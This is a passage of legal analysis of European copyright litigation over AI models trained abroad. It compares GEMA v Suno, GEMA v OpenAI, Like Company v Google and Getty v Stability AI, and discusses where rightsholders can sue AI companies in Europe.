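| Suno keeps the model on servers in Germany for users there | Yes, strongly |

The edge servers are therefore more useful as evidence of whom Suno meant to serve than as a separate test. They resemble the haulage firm in *Donner*, an outside company that brought the product to German customers on the seller's behalf. Even if the provider chose the server locations automatically, Suno was paying for faster service to the users near them.

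By relying on the DSA in its defence, Suno also implied that it had a substantial connection to the EU, although not necessarily to Germany. The DSA applies only to services with such a connection. For a company with no establishment in the EU, that means a significant number of users in one or more member states or activities aimed at them.

On these facts GEMA would probably have passed a targeting test. If Suno had kept the model in the United States, this would have been harder, and GEMA would have needed other evidence, such as German advertising, a German version of the website or the number of paying customers in Germany. The judgment mentions none of these, and GEMA had little reason to collect such evidence as long as Suno did not dispute the point.

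An earlier German case suggests how a court might decide if a service had no servers in Germany. In 2018 the Frankfurt Regional Court applied German copyright law to Project Gutenberg, an American volunteer library of free e-books. The library had put online 18 books by Heinrich Mann, Thomas Mann and Alfred Döblin that were free to use in the United States but still protected in Germany. It sold nothing and had no German servers, but the court found that its website was also aimed at Germany, partly because the books and some of the site's pages were in German.

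### Geo-blocking and VPNs

If targeting is the test, a provider should be able to avoid German law by blocking users in Germany. The usual method is geo-blocking, which refuses connections from internet addresses in a particular country. Users can often get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through a server in another country.

The EU Court received a case on this problem, *Anne Frank Fonds* (C-788/24). Parts of Anne Frank's manuscripts remain under copyright in the Netherlands until 2037 but are free to use in Belgium. A group of institutions, including the Anne Frank House in Amsterdam, published a scholarly edition online and blocked access from the Netherlands. The Swiss foundation that holds the copyright sued, arguing that Dutch readers could still open the edition with a VPN.

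In November 2024 the Dutch Supreme Court asked the EU Court whether publishing a work online is a communication to the public of a country only if the publisher targets that country. It also asked whether a publisher that blocks a country with up-to-date geo-blocking still communicates the work there when users can bypass the block. The first question shows that the Dutch court did not think *Donner* and *Sportradar* had settled whether the right of communication to the public requires targeting.

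In January 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised the EU Court that effective geo-blocking is enough, even if some people get around it with a VPN. His opinion does not bind the court. No block is perfect, so under the opposite rule a publisher could use a work online only if it was free to do so in every member state. The longest term of protection in any member state would then, in practice, apply across the EU.

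Under Rantos's approach, Suno could stop communicating the six pieces in Germany by blocking German users effectively. It would still have to remove the model from German servers, because the ban on stored copies applies whether or not anyone can use them. Blocking alone also would not remove the presumption that Suno would infringe again.

A subscription service would also find it harder than a free website to show that its block was effective. The publishers of the manuscripts may know only a visitor's internet address. Suno registers users and takes payments, so it may have other evidence of where they live. If it blocked German addresses but kept charging German customers who connected through a VPN, a court could conclude that it still meant to serve them.

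Project Gutenberg blocked all visitors from Germany until a settlement in 2021, after which it withheld only the 18 disputed books from them. Suno cannot withhold six songs this way, because they are not separate files in its model. It would have to filter what users enter or what the generator produces. Suno's filter for copyrighted lyrics may not be enough, because the soundalike nonsense text in *Bob's Confetti* would pass a filter that checks only for exact wording.

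## Other European cases over models trained abroad

In three other European cases, rightsholders sued over AI models trained abroad or in a place no court established. GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich, the publisher Like Company sued Google in Budapest, and the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London. None of these courts has decided whether training outside Europe infringed copyright.

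### GEMA v OpenAI

On 11 November 2025, almost nine months before the Suno judgment, LG München I ruled largely for GEMA in a case over song lyrics in ChatGPT (42 O 14139/24). The court's 42nd civil chamber, which specialises in copyright according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025), decided both cases.

GEMA sued an American company in the OpenAI group and its Irish subsidiary. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I — 11 November 2025* (2025) reports that the claim covered lyrics by nine well-known German authors. One of the songs was "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and GEMA has now won against OpenAI over the song's lyrics and against Suno over its music. The court dismissed only GEMA's claims that OpenAI had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

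Jurisdiction was much simpler than in the Suno case. GEMA won orders about copies and outputs in Germany, and a German court can normally hear claims about wrongful acts committed there. For the Irish company, this follows from Brussels I bis. For the American company, it follows from the German venue rules that also covered Suno's acts in Germany. The judges did not need the broad reading of Section 131(2) VGG that they later used to take jurisdiction over Suno's training.

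#### Lyrics in the model

GEMA's evidence was also simpler. It had asked ChatGPT for a named song's lyrics, its chorus, or its first and second verses. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained versions 4 and 4o on the lyrics. According to passages of the ruling translated by datenrecht.ch, a website on data law, the judges found the lyrics clearly recognisable in the answers and concluded that the models contained them.

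The judges mentioned that another way to detect memorisation is to measure the probability a model assigns to each next word, which is usually very high when it repeats a memorised text. They did not need this method, because they could compare known training texts directly with the outputs. A long passage of lyrics produced from a song's title is hard to explain by chance. Suno could argue that the lyrics GEMA entered had shaped the melody, but GEMA had given ChatGPT neither the lyrics nor anything that would determine them.

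OpenAI argued that its models only reflect relationships between words, learned from the training data as a whole. The judges thought it didn't matter whether one called this storing, copying or learning, as long as the lyrics were in the model and could be reproduced from it. Suno made a similar argument about sounds and lost for much the same reason.

In the 2025 judgment, however, the judges described memorisation as a complete transfer of training data into the parameters, whereas in 2026 they required only that the parameters take in part of a work's content. The broader wording suited the Suno case, where some outputs differed from the originals in chords or tempo. The judges had already accepted in 2025 that a copy can reproduce a work in altered form, so the change was not abrupt. But a higher court could endorse the ruling on lyrics and still want better evidence for a song such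 as "Rasputin".

Under both judgments, the text and data mining exception can cover preparatory copies but not works that remain in the model. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, describes the OpenAI ruling more broadly, saying that the exception did not apply to training the model itself. But in the translated passages, the court accepts that training falls within the exception in principle, and excludes it only where the model keeps works as well as extracting information from them.

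The judges also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. They did so because GEMA's prompts were simple, according to a summary of the ruling in the Bavarian state's legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). The Suno judges applied the same reasoning to prompts containing complete lyrics. This was a larger step, and it was possible only because GEMA's claim covered just the music.

#### The place of training

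The judges did not decide where OpenAI had trained its models or whether the training was lawful there, because they did not need to. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, they ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. German copyright law applies to a copy on a German server wherever the developer made the model, just as it applies to an unlicensed CD sold in Germany wherever it was made.

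The ruling therefore gave GEMA no remedy against future training in the United States. OpenAI could remove the models from German servers and keep training new ones on the same lyrics there, although it would still face claims over outputs in Germany. GEMA asked for more in its case against Suno, where it added a request about American training three weeks before the OpenAI judgment.

Under the court's later reading of Section 131(2), GEMA could have added a similar request against OpenAI's American company. It could not have used that provision against OpenAI's Irish company, because Brussels I bis governs German courts' jurisdiction over companies domiciled in Ireland. A collecting society may therefore find it easier to sue an American company in Munich over training done abroad than to sue a European one.

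The OpenAI case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The official text of LG München I (2025) gives the appeal number, 6 U 3662/25 e, but no decision date, and Hogan Lovells list the appeal as pending. The Higher Regional Court also hears appeals in cases like Suno's, so its view on whether a model contains memorised lyrics will matter for memorised music too. But the court has no reason to rule on jurisdiction over American training or on fair use in the OpenAI case.

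### Like Company v Google

Like Company runs several web portals in Hungary, including one with free articles about Lake Balaton. It sued Google Ireland over the chatbot Gemini. The company claimed that Google had trained Gemini's language models on its articles, and that the chatbot had repeatedly reproduced them and made them available between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024.

Google Ireland is domiciled in the EU, so Brussels I bis determines whether a Hungarian court may hear the claim. The Hungarian court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice but did not ask about jurisdiction. It made the referral on 3 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, and the EU Court held a hearing on 10 March 2026, the day after the Munich hearing in the Suno case.

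Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it relies only on the press publishers' right, not on copyright in the articles (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Article 15(1) of the DSM Directive created this right, which lets publishers established in the EU control how online services copy their publications and make them available, but only for online uses.

#### The dolphins at Lake Balaton

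Like Company's example was a July 2023 article about a singer, Kozsó, who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, it described a special 25-metre pool and critics who feared that the dolphins would not adapt. The article mentioned neither the pool nor the critics.

Gemini's summary of the article is poor evidence that Google trained on it. Gemini can look up web pages while it answers a question, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), so even an accurate summary could come from a page it had just retrieved, with no trace of the article in the model's parameters. GEMA could infer memorisation from outputs because Suno and OpenAI did not dispute that they had trained on the works. Like Company had neither an admission nor an output that pointed clearly to training.

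The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, called the Hungarian reference "factually murky". It urged the EU Court to be cautious because a ruling based on so little factual detail could have far-reaching effects on AI training.

#### The questions and the Advocate General's opinion

The Hungarian court asked four questions. Two were about whether training involves reproducing the publisher's articles and, if so, whether the text and data mining exception permits this. The other two were about whether the chatbot's answers reproduce the articles or make them available to the public. As described in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), none of the four was about where the training took place.

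Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the EU Court to reject both questions about training as inadmissible because they were hypothetical. He reasoned that nothing suggested Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and that the press publishers' right does not cover training because training is not an online use of a press publication.

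The second reason follows from Like Company's choice of right. If it had claimed copyright in the articles, it could have relied on the general reproduction right in Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive, which is not limited to online uses. But it would still have needed evidence that Google had copied the articles.

Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, nevertheless discussed training at length to assist the court, and warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. Part of this discussion concerns whether EU law can protect works against training carried out outside the EU. This issue falls within the questions that he thinks the court should not answer, so the judges will not rule on it if they follow his advice.

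Even a ruling on that issue would not decide whether the Munich court was right about Suno's training. If EU law does not apply to copying in the United States, a European court must judge that copying under foreign law, as the Munich court did. If it does apply, rightsholders gain a further claim that GEMA did not bring. The EU Court also could not use this case to settle whether Section 131(2) VGG gives a German court jurisdiction over an American company, because that is a question of German law.

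A ruling that EU law reaches training abroad would matter more to other rightsholders, because a publisher could then sue over training in Oregon or Singapore under the law of an EU member state without showing that the training infringed local law. Such a ruling would extend European copyright much further than the Suno judgment did, and it would be hard to reconcile with the country-of-protection rule.

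#### Training and the mining exception

On the substance, Szpunar considers that training involves reproducing works but that the text and data mining exception generally permits it. Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case* reports Like Company's contrary argument that the training caused economic harm and did not serve scientific research. The second point is weak because the exception at issue, Article 4 of the DSM Directive, does not require a scientific purpose, unlike Article 3.

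The argument about harm has more support, because EU law subjects exceptions to a "three-step test". An exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder. Szpunar concluded that this test does not require a narrower reading of the exception. The Munich judges saw more danger to authors, but they were concerned with models that reproduce songs and compete with the originals.

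The Munich court's position and Szpunar's are closer than they look. The Munich judges objected to the songs that remained in the model, not to preparatory copies as such, and Szpunar also discusses the trained model separately from the earlier stages. A judgment that training is generally permitted would therefore not automatically help Suno. The Munich court also found that Suno had no lawful access to the recordings.

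#### What counts as an infringing answer

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as a defeat for Google. That fits the part about the chatbot's answers better than the part about training. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarises Szpunar's view as follows. Whether the chatbot's use of an article falls under the publisher's reproduction right depends on two factors:

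- whether the chatbot gained access to the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall
- whether its answer repeats the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original

Anyone may repeat facts. Rijo notes that the dolphin summary probably fails this test, so Like Company could lose even if the judges adopt everything Szpunar proposes. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly agree to such use when they put articles online for free.

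For the making-available right, Szpunar considers whether the article's form of expression is *systematically* recognisable in answers to questions about it. This resembles the Munich court's reason for rejecting GEMA's claim under the same right. GEMA could rely instead on the broader right of communication to the public, but press publishers cannot, because Article 15(1) gives them only the reproduction and making-available rights.

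Szpunar's test for responsibility also differs from the Munich court's. He would hold a provider responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against that use. The Munich judges relied mainly on the fact that Suno had trained the model and supplied the music. A developer with working filters would have a better defence under Szpunar's test, but the court would have to examine how well those filters work, which the Munich judges could largely avoid.

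Szpunar also considers that applying Article 15(1) to Gemini's use of the articles respects the principle of territoriality, under which a right covers only acts within the territory that grants it. EU law can therefore apply to a chatbot's answers even if it does not apply to the chatbot's training.

The judges began deliberating after the opinion and will give judgment later. Their judgment will bind the Hungarian court and other national courts that face the same question, including German courts deciding whether a model contains a copy. If it covers only the chatbot's answers, settling the disagreement over memorised works will require another reference.

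### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images and related companies sued Stability AI, the English company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in January 2023. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its photographs for training. The High Court in London could clearly hear a case against an English company, but Getty's reliance on UK copyright was a problem because that law covers copying only in the United Kingdom.

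#### Why Getty dropped the training claim

By the trial, Getty had accepted that it had no evidence that Stability trained or developed the model in the UK. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports that Getty abandoned its copyright claims about training and outputs, and that its database right claim failed as a result. The judge, Joanna Smith, therefore never ruled on whether the training was lawful. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* explains that she later required wording in the court's order to make this clear.

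The High Court had jurisdiction over Stability AI, but Getty's claim failed under UK copyright law because Getty could not show an infringing act on UK territory. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) says that Getty dropped the claim "for jurisdictional reasons". This common description confuses the court's jurisdiction with the territorial scope of UK copyright law.

English courts can decide claims about foreign copyright. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), the UK Supreme Court let the makers of *Star Wars* sue an English prop designer in London for infringing their American copyright. Getty could therefore, in principle, have asked the High Court to judge training in the United States under American law, much as GEMA did in Munich. It would have had to show where the training took place and answer a fair use defence. Getty instead relied on UK law in London and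 sued separately in the United States.

This makes the Munich ruling look less exceptional in one respect, since in both cases a European court applied American copyright law to American acts. The Suno case is unusual in that the defendant was a foreign company. Ainsworth lived and worked in England, so the English courts could hear the case against him without a provision like Section 131(2) VGG.

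#### The model as an imported copy

With the training claim gone, Getty relied on secondary infringement. UK law prohibits anyone from importing or dealing commercially in an "infringing copy" if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. An article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

Suppose a factory in Manila presses unlicensed DVDs of a British film and a trader ships 500 of them to Liverpool. Pressing the discs in Manila does not infringe UK copyright. But because pressing them in Liverpool would have, the trader is liable for importing them if he knew or should have known that they were infringing copies.

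Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such a product. It claimed that Stability would have infringed its copyright if it had made the model's weights in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). People in Britain could use or download the finished model. If the argument had succeeded, a company that trained a model abroad would have risked liability as soon as it brought the model into the UK.

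The law firm CMS reports that Smith thought an AI model could in principle be an "article", even though it is not a physical object. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it is or contains a copy of a work, and that Stable Diffusion did not meet that test. Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* quotes the ruling that the model "does not store or reproduce any copyright works (and has never done so)".

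Under Smith's distinction, the DVDs are covered because they still contain the film when they arrive in Liverpool. She found that training had changed the weights of Stable Diffusion without leaving any photographs in them, so the model was not covered. Getty won only a narrow part of its trade mark claim, over old images on which the generator had reproduced iStock and Getty Images watermarks.

#### How far London and Munich disagree

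In November 2025, the London and Munich courts reached opposite results within a week of each other on whether a trained model contains copies. The conflict is smaller than it appears because the courts had different evidence. The Munich judges found copies only because OpenAI's models returned the lyrics and, in the later case, because Suno's model returned the songs. They agreed that a model that learns only patterns contains no copies. In London, Smith had no comparable evidence that the model contained Getty's photographs, and Getty's legal argument did not depend on the model containing them.

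The judge's finding therefore applies only to Stable Diffusion, on the evidence given at trial, and leaves open whether an image model can memorise a photograph. If GEMA brought its Suno evidence to London and she accepted it, she could find that Suno's model contained the songs and still follow her own reasoning about infringing copies. Sending the model to a British server might then count as importing an infringing copy.

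The Munich judges treated a song as stored even if the model reproduced it only after many attempts and in altered form. An English judge might be less willing to call that a copy. English law also protects a work against copying in any material form, including electronic storage, so any disagreement would probably be over how to apply that wording.

#### The appeal

On 16 December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. CMS reports that Stability received this permission, but Getty had lost on the point and needed permission to appeal. According to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, Smith refused Stability permission to challenge the trade mark ruling, but Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly.

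In her reasons, published by The National Archives as *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith called the issue a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers could differ. No court had considered before what "infringing copy" means for an AI model. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

Getty will argue that an infringing copy need not contain a copy of the work, Tobitt (2025) reported in the trade magazine Press Gazette. If the Court of Appeal agrees, a model would be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have involved unlawful copying, even if the model stores no copy of the work.

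Getty's reading could affect developers more than the Munich rulings do. GEMA had to show that particular songs remained in the model, but under Getty's reading a photographer whose pictures were in the training data might succeed even if the model could never reproduce any of them. The photographer would still have to prove that the developer used the pictures, that someone imported the model into the UK or dealt with it there, and that this person had reason to know it was an infringing copy. A company that kept its model on American servers and let British users access it only over the internet could argue that it had imported nothing.

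A weakness of the argument is that such a broad reading could make a product an infringing copy because of how someone made it, even if it contained nothing of the work. The word "copy" counts against that reading. Getty answers that, under the statute, an article is an infringing copy if making it would have infringed, and that the courts should apply this definition as Parliament wrote it.

### Comparison with the Suno ruling

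| | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *Like Company v Google* | *Getty v Stability AI* | *GEMA v Suno* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | American and Irish companies | Irish company | English company | American company |
| Place of training | Not decided | Not established | No evidence that it was in the UK | United States |
| Rights claimed | German copyright | EU press publishers' right | Mainly UK copyright | German and US copyright |
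| Ruling on the training | None | None so far | None, because Getty withdrew the claim | Infringement under US law |
| Copies in the model | Yes | No ruling so far | No | Yes |

The courts differed on whether the models contained copies mostly because the evidence differed. GEMA had outputs that matched known training works, whereas Getty did not prove that the weights contained its photographs. Like Company could not even show that Google had trained on its articles. A stronger legal argument would not have helped, because every country's copyright law requires the claimant to prove copying.

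The effect of the place of training depended on what the claimants asked for. Getty claimed only UK rights, so the lack of evidence of training in Britain ended its claim. GEMA also asked for protection in the United States, which is largely why the court ruled on Suno's training there and applied another law to it. GEMA's case against OpenAI is the clearest comparison because the claimant and the chamber were the same.

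Under the UK's rule on imported copies, a court considers whether making an article in Britain would have infringed copyright, so it can assess something made abroad under UK law. The Munich judges had no such rule for Suno's training and had to consider American fair use. A commercial developer would also find such copying harder to defend in a UK court, because the UK's exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research.

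The other legal difference is Section 131(2) VGG, a provision for collecting societies that GEMA needed to bring Suno's training in the US before a German court. Getty could sue Stability in England, Stability's home country, and Like Company could use the EU's common jurisdiction rules against Google Ireland. Neither could have used Section 131(2), even with GEMA's evidence and the same requests.

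## Where other claimants can sue AI companies in Europe

A record label, a publisher or a novelist cannot use Section 131 VGG, the rule that let GEMA sue in Munich over Suno's training in the United States. They have to rely on general jurisdiction rules, which depend mainly on where the defendant has its seat. Brussels I bis applies if the seat is in the EU. Otherwise, each member state mostly uses its own rules, so a French court may be able to hear a claim that German courts cannot.

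Many AI groups have companies in both the US and Europe. An American parent may have trained the model while an Irish subsidiary runs the service for European users, so claimants first have to work out which company copied what.

### Companies with a seat in the EU

Article 4 of Brussels I bis lets anyone sue a company in the member state where it is domiciled. Under Article 63, a company is domiciled where it has its registered seat, its central administration or its main place of business. The claim can concern conduct anywhere in the world. If a developer based in Paris copied a Lisbon photographer's pictures in Texas to train an image model, the photographer could sue over that copying in France, and the French judges would apply American copyright law.

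The judges could not send the claimant to Texas just because a court there was better placed to hear the case. In *Owusu v Jackson* (2005), a British man injured on a Jamaican beach sued in England, where one of the defendants lived. The EU Court of Justice held that the English courts could not decline the claim against that defendant on the ground that Jamaica was the more suitable forum.

In cases about wrongful acts, Article 7(2) also lets claimants sue in the courts for the place where the harmful event occurred or may occur. This covers both the place where the defendant acted and the place where the damage arose. Online copyright infringement can cause damage in every country where people can open the website.

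Peter Pinckney, who lived in Toulouse, claimed to be the author of songs that an Austrian company had pressed on CD without his permission. British companies then sold the CDs online. In *Pinckney* (C-170/12, 2013), the EU Court held that he could sue the Austrian company in Toulouse because people there could order the CDs from a website. But the French court could award damages only for the harm in France.

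In *Hejduk* (C-441/13, 2015), a German energy agency had put an Austrian photographer's pictures of buildings on its website. The agency objected to being sued in Vienna because its site, with a .de address, was not aimed at Austria. The EU Court held that the Austrian court had jurisdiction because people in Austria could open the site, even if it was not aimed at them. However, the Austrian court could again deal only with the damage in Austria.

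The limit on damages can make the local court a poor choice. If an Irish company's image generator cost a photographer 40,000 euros in lost licence fees across the EU, including 3,000 in Austria, she could claim 3,000 in Vienna or the full 40,000 in Dublin. Even if the Vienna court accepted jurisdiction, she might lose the case, because the court might find no infringement of Austrian copyright unless the company had aimed its service at Austria.

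Neither decision helps claimants sue over training in the United States. *Pinckney* requires that the right a claimant relies on be protected in the country where she sues. A claimant suing in Austria over copying in Oregon cannot meet that requirement, because Austrian copyright does not cover the copying and American copyright has no effect in Austria. If the company has its seat in the EU, the court at that seat is therefore normally the only EU court that can hear a claim about American training.

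Under Article 8(1), a claimant who sues one company where it is domiciled can add companies domiciled in other member states to the same case if the claims are so closely connected that separate trials could produce conflicting judgments. In *Painer* (C-145/10, 2011), a photographer sued one Austrian and several German newspaper publishers in Vienna over the same portraits. The EU Court held that differences between the national copyright laws did not by themselves prevent the claims from being heard together.

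However, Article 8(1) does not cover co-defendants domiciled outside the EU, as the EU Court held in *Sapir* (C-645/11, 2013). A novelist who sues an Irish AI company in Dublin cannot use it to add the American parent that trained the model, and has to find another basis for jurisdiction in Irish law.

### *BSH v Electrolux* and rights from outside the EU

On 25 February 2025, the EU Court gave the home court a larger role in patent disputes. BSH, a German household appliance maker, held a European patent on a vacuum cleaner. It sued its Swedish competitor Electrolux in Sweden for infringing the patent there and in several other countries, including Turkey. Electrolux replied that the foreign parts of the patent were invalid and that a Swedish court could not decide this.

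The objection had some basis, because Article 24(4) of Brussels I bis reserves disputes over the validity of a registered right to the courts of the member state that registered it. In *BSH v Electrolux* (C-339/22), the EU Court held that the Swedish court could still hear the infringement claim, but that the validity of the French part of the patent, for example, was for the French courts to decide. Article 24(4) does not reserve disputes for courts outside the EU, so the Swedish court could rule on the validity of the Turkish part, though only as between BSH and Electrolux.

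*BSH* changes less for copyright than for patents. Copyright arises without registration, so Article 24(4) never applied to it, and a home court could already decide whether a foreign copyright existed and whether the defendant had infringed it. For copyright, *BSH* mainly confirms that a home court's jurisdiction extends to rights granted by a country outside the EU. The reasoning should apply to an American copyright as it did to a Turkish patent.

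The Swedish court in *BSH* had jurisdiction because Electrolux has its seat in Sweden, so the ruling doesn't help claimants sue Suno. It therefore exposes European developers to lawsuits more than it does American ones. A developer based in Paris can be sued in France over training in Texas, whoever the claimant is. An American developer that trained in the same data centre can be sued in France only if a French rule for foreign defendants applies.

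A European developer sued in its home courts could have the case delayed if an American lawsuit over the same training began earlier. Articles 33 and 34 of Brussels I bis allow a court to pause a case when a court outside the EU was already dealing with the same or a related dispute. The European court must also expect to be able to recognise the other court's judgment and find that a pause serves the proper administration of justice.

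### American companies with no seat in the EU

Under Article 6(1) of Brussels I bis, national law determines jurisdiction over most claims against companies from outside the EU. The member states have never agreed on common rules for these claims.

In Germany, a record label can sue under Section 32 ZPO, the general rule on jurisdiction for wrongful acts. For online infringements, the Federal Court of Justice follows much the same approach as the EU Court in *Hejduk*. In *An Evening with Marlene Dietrich* (2016), it held that German courts have jurisdiction if German law protects the right and people in Germany can open the website. LG München I cited that decision on how much a claimant must allege. If a service is available throughout Germany, the label can choose among several courts, including LG München I, which ruled for GEMA.

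Section 32 would cover a model on a German server and a service for German users, but not the training, because the copying took place in the United States and could infringe only American rights. The label has no provision like Section 131(2) that would let it add the American claim to the German ones.

Its best remaining chance is Section 23 ZPO, which GEMA pleaded as a fallback and which bases jurisdiction on a defendant's property in Germany. Section 23 treats a debt as property located where the debtor lives, so in theory a Hamburg subscriber's 10-dollar debt to Suno could be enough. But subscribers usually pay in advance, so a German trade mark or bank account would be safer to rely on. Courts also require a sufficient connection to Germany. The Munich court's fallback reasoning would favour a German label on this point if the label also sued over the same model's use in Germany.

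French law is much more generous to claimants. Article 14 of the Civil Code, which dates from 1804, allows a French person to sue a foreigner in France over obligations contracted abroad. The French courts long ago extended it beyond contracts to nearly all civil claims, including those about wrongful acts. Any French person or company can use the article, even if the defendant has never done anything in France.

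Article 5(2) of Brussels I bis prevents claimants from using such rules against defendants domiciled in the EU. Against other defendants, Article 6(2) lets anyone domiciled in a member state use that state's rules as its nationals can. A Danish songwriter living in Lyon could therefore rely on Article 14 against an American company. French courts look at the nationality of whoever sues, but they disregard an assignment made only to obtain a French forum.

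Article 14 goes further than the Munich court's reading of Section 131(2), which Lutzi called exorbitant. GEMA had to allege that Suno had infringed copyright in Germany, but Article 14 would let a French novelist sue over training in California by a company that had never had a French user.

Article 14 does not make French law applicable, though. Rome II would require French judges to apply American law, including fair use, to copying in the United States. In 2008, a Paris court applied American law to Google's image search and found fair use, in a case brought by SAIF, a French collecting society for visual artists. The appeal court later applied French law instead.

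In 2009 another Paris court ruled for French publishers whose books Google had scanned in the United States. Google argued for American law, but the judges chose French law because they thought the dispute was most closely linked to France. That reasoning would be hard to repeat today because Rome II, which did not yet cover the facts of that case, has a rule for intellectual property with no exception for a country with closer links.

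Denmark applies Brussels I bis through a separate agreement with the EU. The Danish Administration of Justice Act also lets claimants sue foreign defendants where an infringement took place and, for some claims, where the defendant has property when the case begins. Denmark does not take part in Rome II, so a Danish court would use Danish rules to choose the applicable law. It would probably still apply American law to copying in America, since the idea that copyright is territorial also underlies the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty.

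Italy's 1995 act on private international law extends the special forums of the Brussels Convention, the predecessor of Brussels I bis, to defendants from outside the EU. Those forums include the rule on co-defendants, so a claimant who sues an AI company's Italian subsidiary at its seat may be able to add the American parent. Article 8(1) of Brussels I bis would not allow this.

### Cases before European courts

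The Danish case against Suno is the closest to GEMA's. Koda, the Danish collecting society for music, sued in Copenhagen City Court on 4 November 2025. In its announcement, Koda (2025) named "Barbie Girl" by Aqua, "Final Song" by MØ, "A Beautiful Life" by Christopher and three other songs, and said it had concrete evidence of infringement for each. Wieduwilt reports in *Denmark's Koda sues Suno for copying Aqua's "Barbie Girl" and other hits* that Koda relied on the Danish Copyright Act and immediately asked for a referral to a high court because the case raised fundamental questions.

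*PRS for Music joins Koda's Suno lawsuit in Denmark* (Boles, 2026) reports that the case is now before the Eastern High Court. The court has not yet ruled. The move could matter for the rest of Europe because a party that loses at first instance in a Danish high court can appeal to the Supreme Court, which would normally have to refer open questions of EU law to the EU Court.

Koda says Suno trained on its members' music without permission and copied and stored their songs. If Koda relies only on Danish law, its claim about training faces a difficulty because Suno trained its model in the United States. Koda would have to show a relevant act in Denmark, such as storing a model that contains the songs or offering the songs to Danish users. Danish law has no equivalent of Section 131(2) that would let Koda include the American copying in its claim.

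PRS for Music, the British collecting society, announced on 3 December 2026 that it had joined the case. PRS has 190,000 members, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Oasis og Coldplay bliver del af dansk AI-søgsmål mod musiktjeneste* (2026), and has added evidence about "Wonderwall", "Fix You", "Last Christmas" and "Take On Me". For "Take On Me", the two societies rely on a musicological assessment they commissioned, which found similarities in melody, rhythm and tonality and concluded that Suno's output was beyond doubt a cover version. Boles notes that Suno has not published a response to the Danish claim.

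PRS joined Koda's case against Suno as an intervener rather than a claimant. An intervener that supports one side normally brings no claim of its own, so the court does not need separate jurisdiction over PRS's dispute with Suno. PRS therefore does not have to find its own forum, but it should not expect a win by Koda to bring damages for PRS's members. PRS nevertheless described joining the case as the most effective way to enforce its members' rights.

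The French case against Meta could test Article 14. The claimants are the publishers' association SNE, the writers' society SGDL, and SNAC, which represents authors and composers. According to CMS, they sued on 6 March 2025 before the third chamber of the Paris Judicial Court. They accuse Meta of training its Llama language models on protected books, notably through Books3, a dataset of about 200,000 titles. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending.

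In *Authors and Publishers Unite in Lawsuit against Meta to Protect Copyright* (2025), SNE, SGDL and SNAC explain that they sued after finding many works from SNE's members in Meta's training datasets. They sued the American parent, Meta Platforms Inc. They could not have used Article 14 against Meta's Irish subsidiary. CMS reports that the claim had not been made public by April 2025, so it is unclear whether the associations rely on Article 14 or on harm in France.

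The answer will affect what the French associations have to prove. If they claim for copying in the United States, the Paris court should apply the same law under which Meta won *Kadrey*, but they could try to provide the evidence of market harm that was missing in that case. If they claim under French copyright law, they need to show an act in France. Meta lets people download Llama, but *Kadrey* suggests that at least the models tested in that case reproduced very little of the claimants' books.

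Their second claim, for economic parasitism, might avoid some of these problems. In French law, parasitism means profiting from another business's investment without paying for it. Rome II generally subjects unfair competition claims to the law of the affected market or the country where the damage occurs, so the associations could argue for French law even though the training took place abroad. Meta can reply that this is really a copyright claim, and French courts usually expect a parasitism claim to rest on facts beyond the infringement itself.

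A second Danish case depends even more on where the training took place. DPCMO, a collecting society for the Danish press, announced in February 2026 that it was suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's training and answers. According to *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court* (Rønde, 2026), OpenAI trained on Danish press publications until at least the summer of 2024, but Denmark introduced the text and data mining exception only in the summer of 2023. DPCMO's members could not opt out before then either.

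This argument is strong if Danish law governs the training, because OpenAI could not rely on the exception for copies it made before the exception existed. If OpenAI made the copies in the United States, the date of the Danish exception is irrelevant, and the question is whether American law excuses the copying as fair use. Rønde does not name the court or the OpenAI company that DPCMO is suing. Brussels I bis would determine whether a Danish court can hear a claim against the Irish company, while Danish law would determine whether it can hear one against the American company.

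The Italian media companies RTI and Medusa sued Perplexity AI in Italy for allegedly training on their films and programmes. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* dates the claim to 3 December 2025 and lists it as pending. Perplexity is based in San Francisco, so the Italian rules for foreign defendants would apply if RTI and Medusa sued the American parent.

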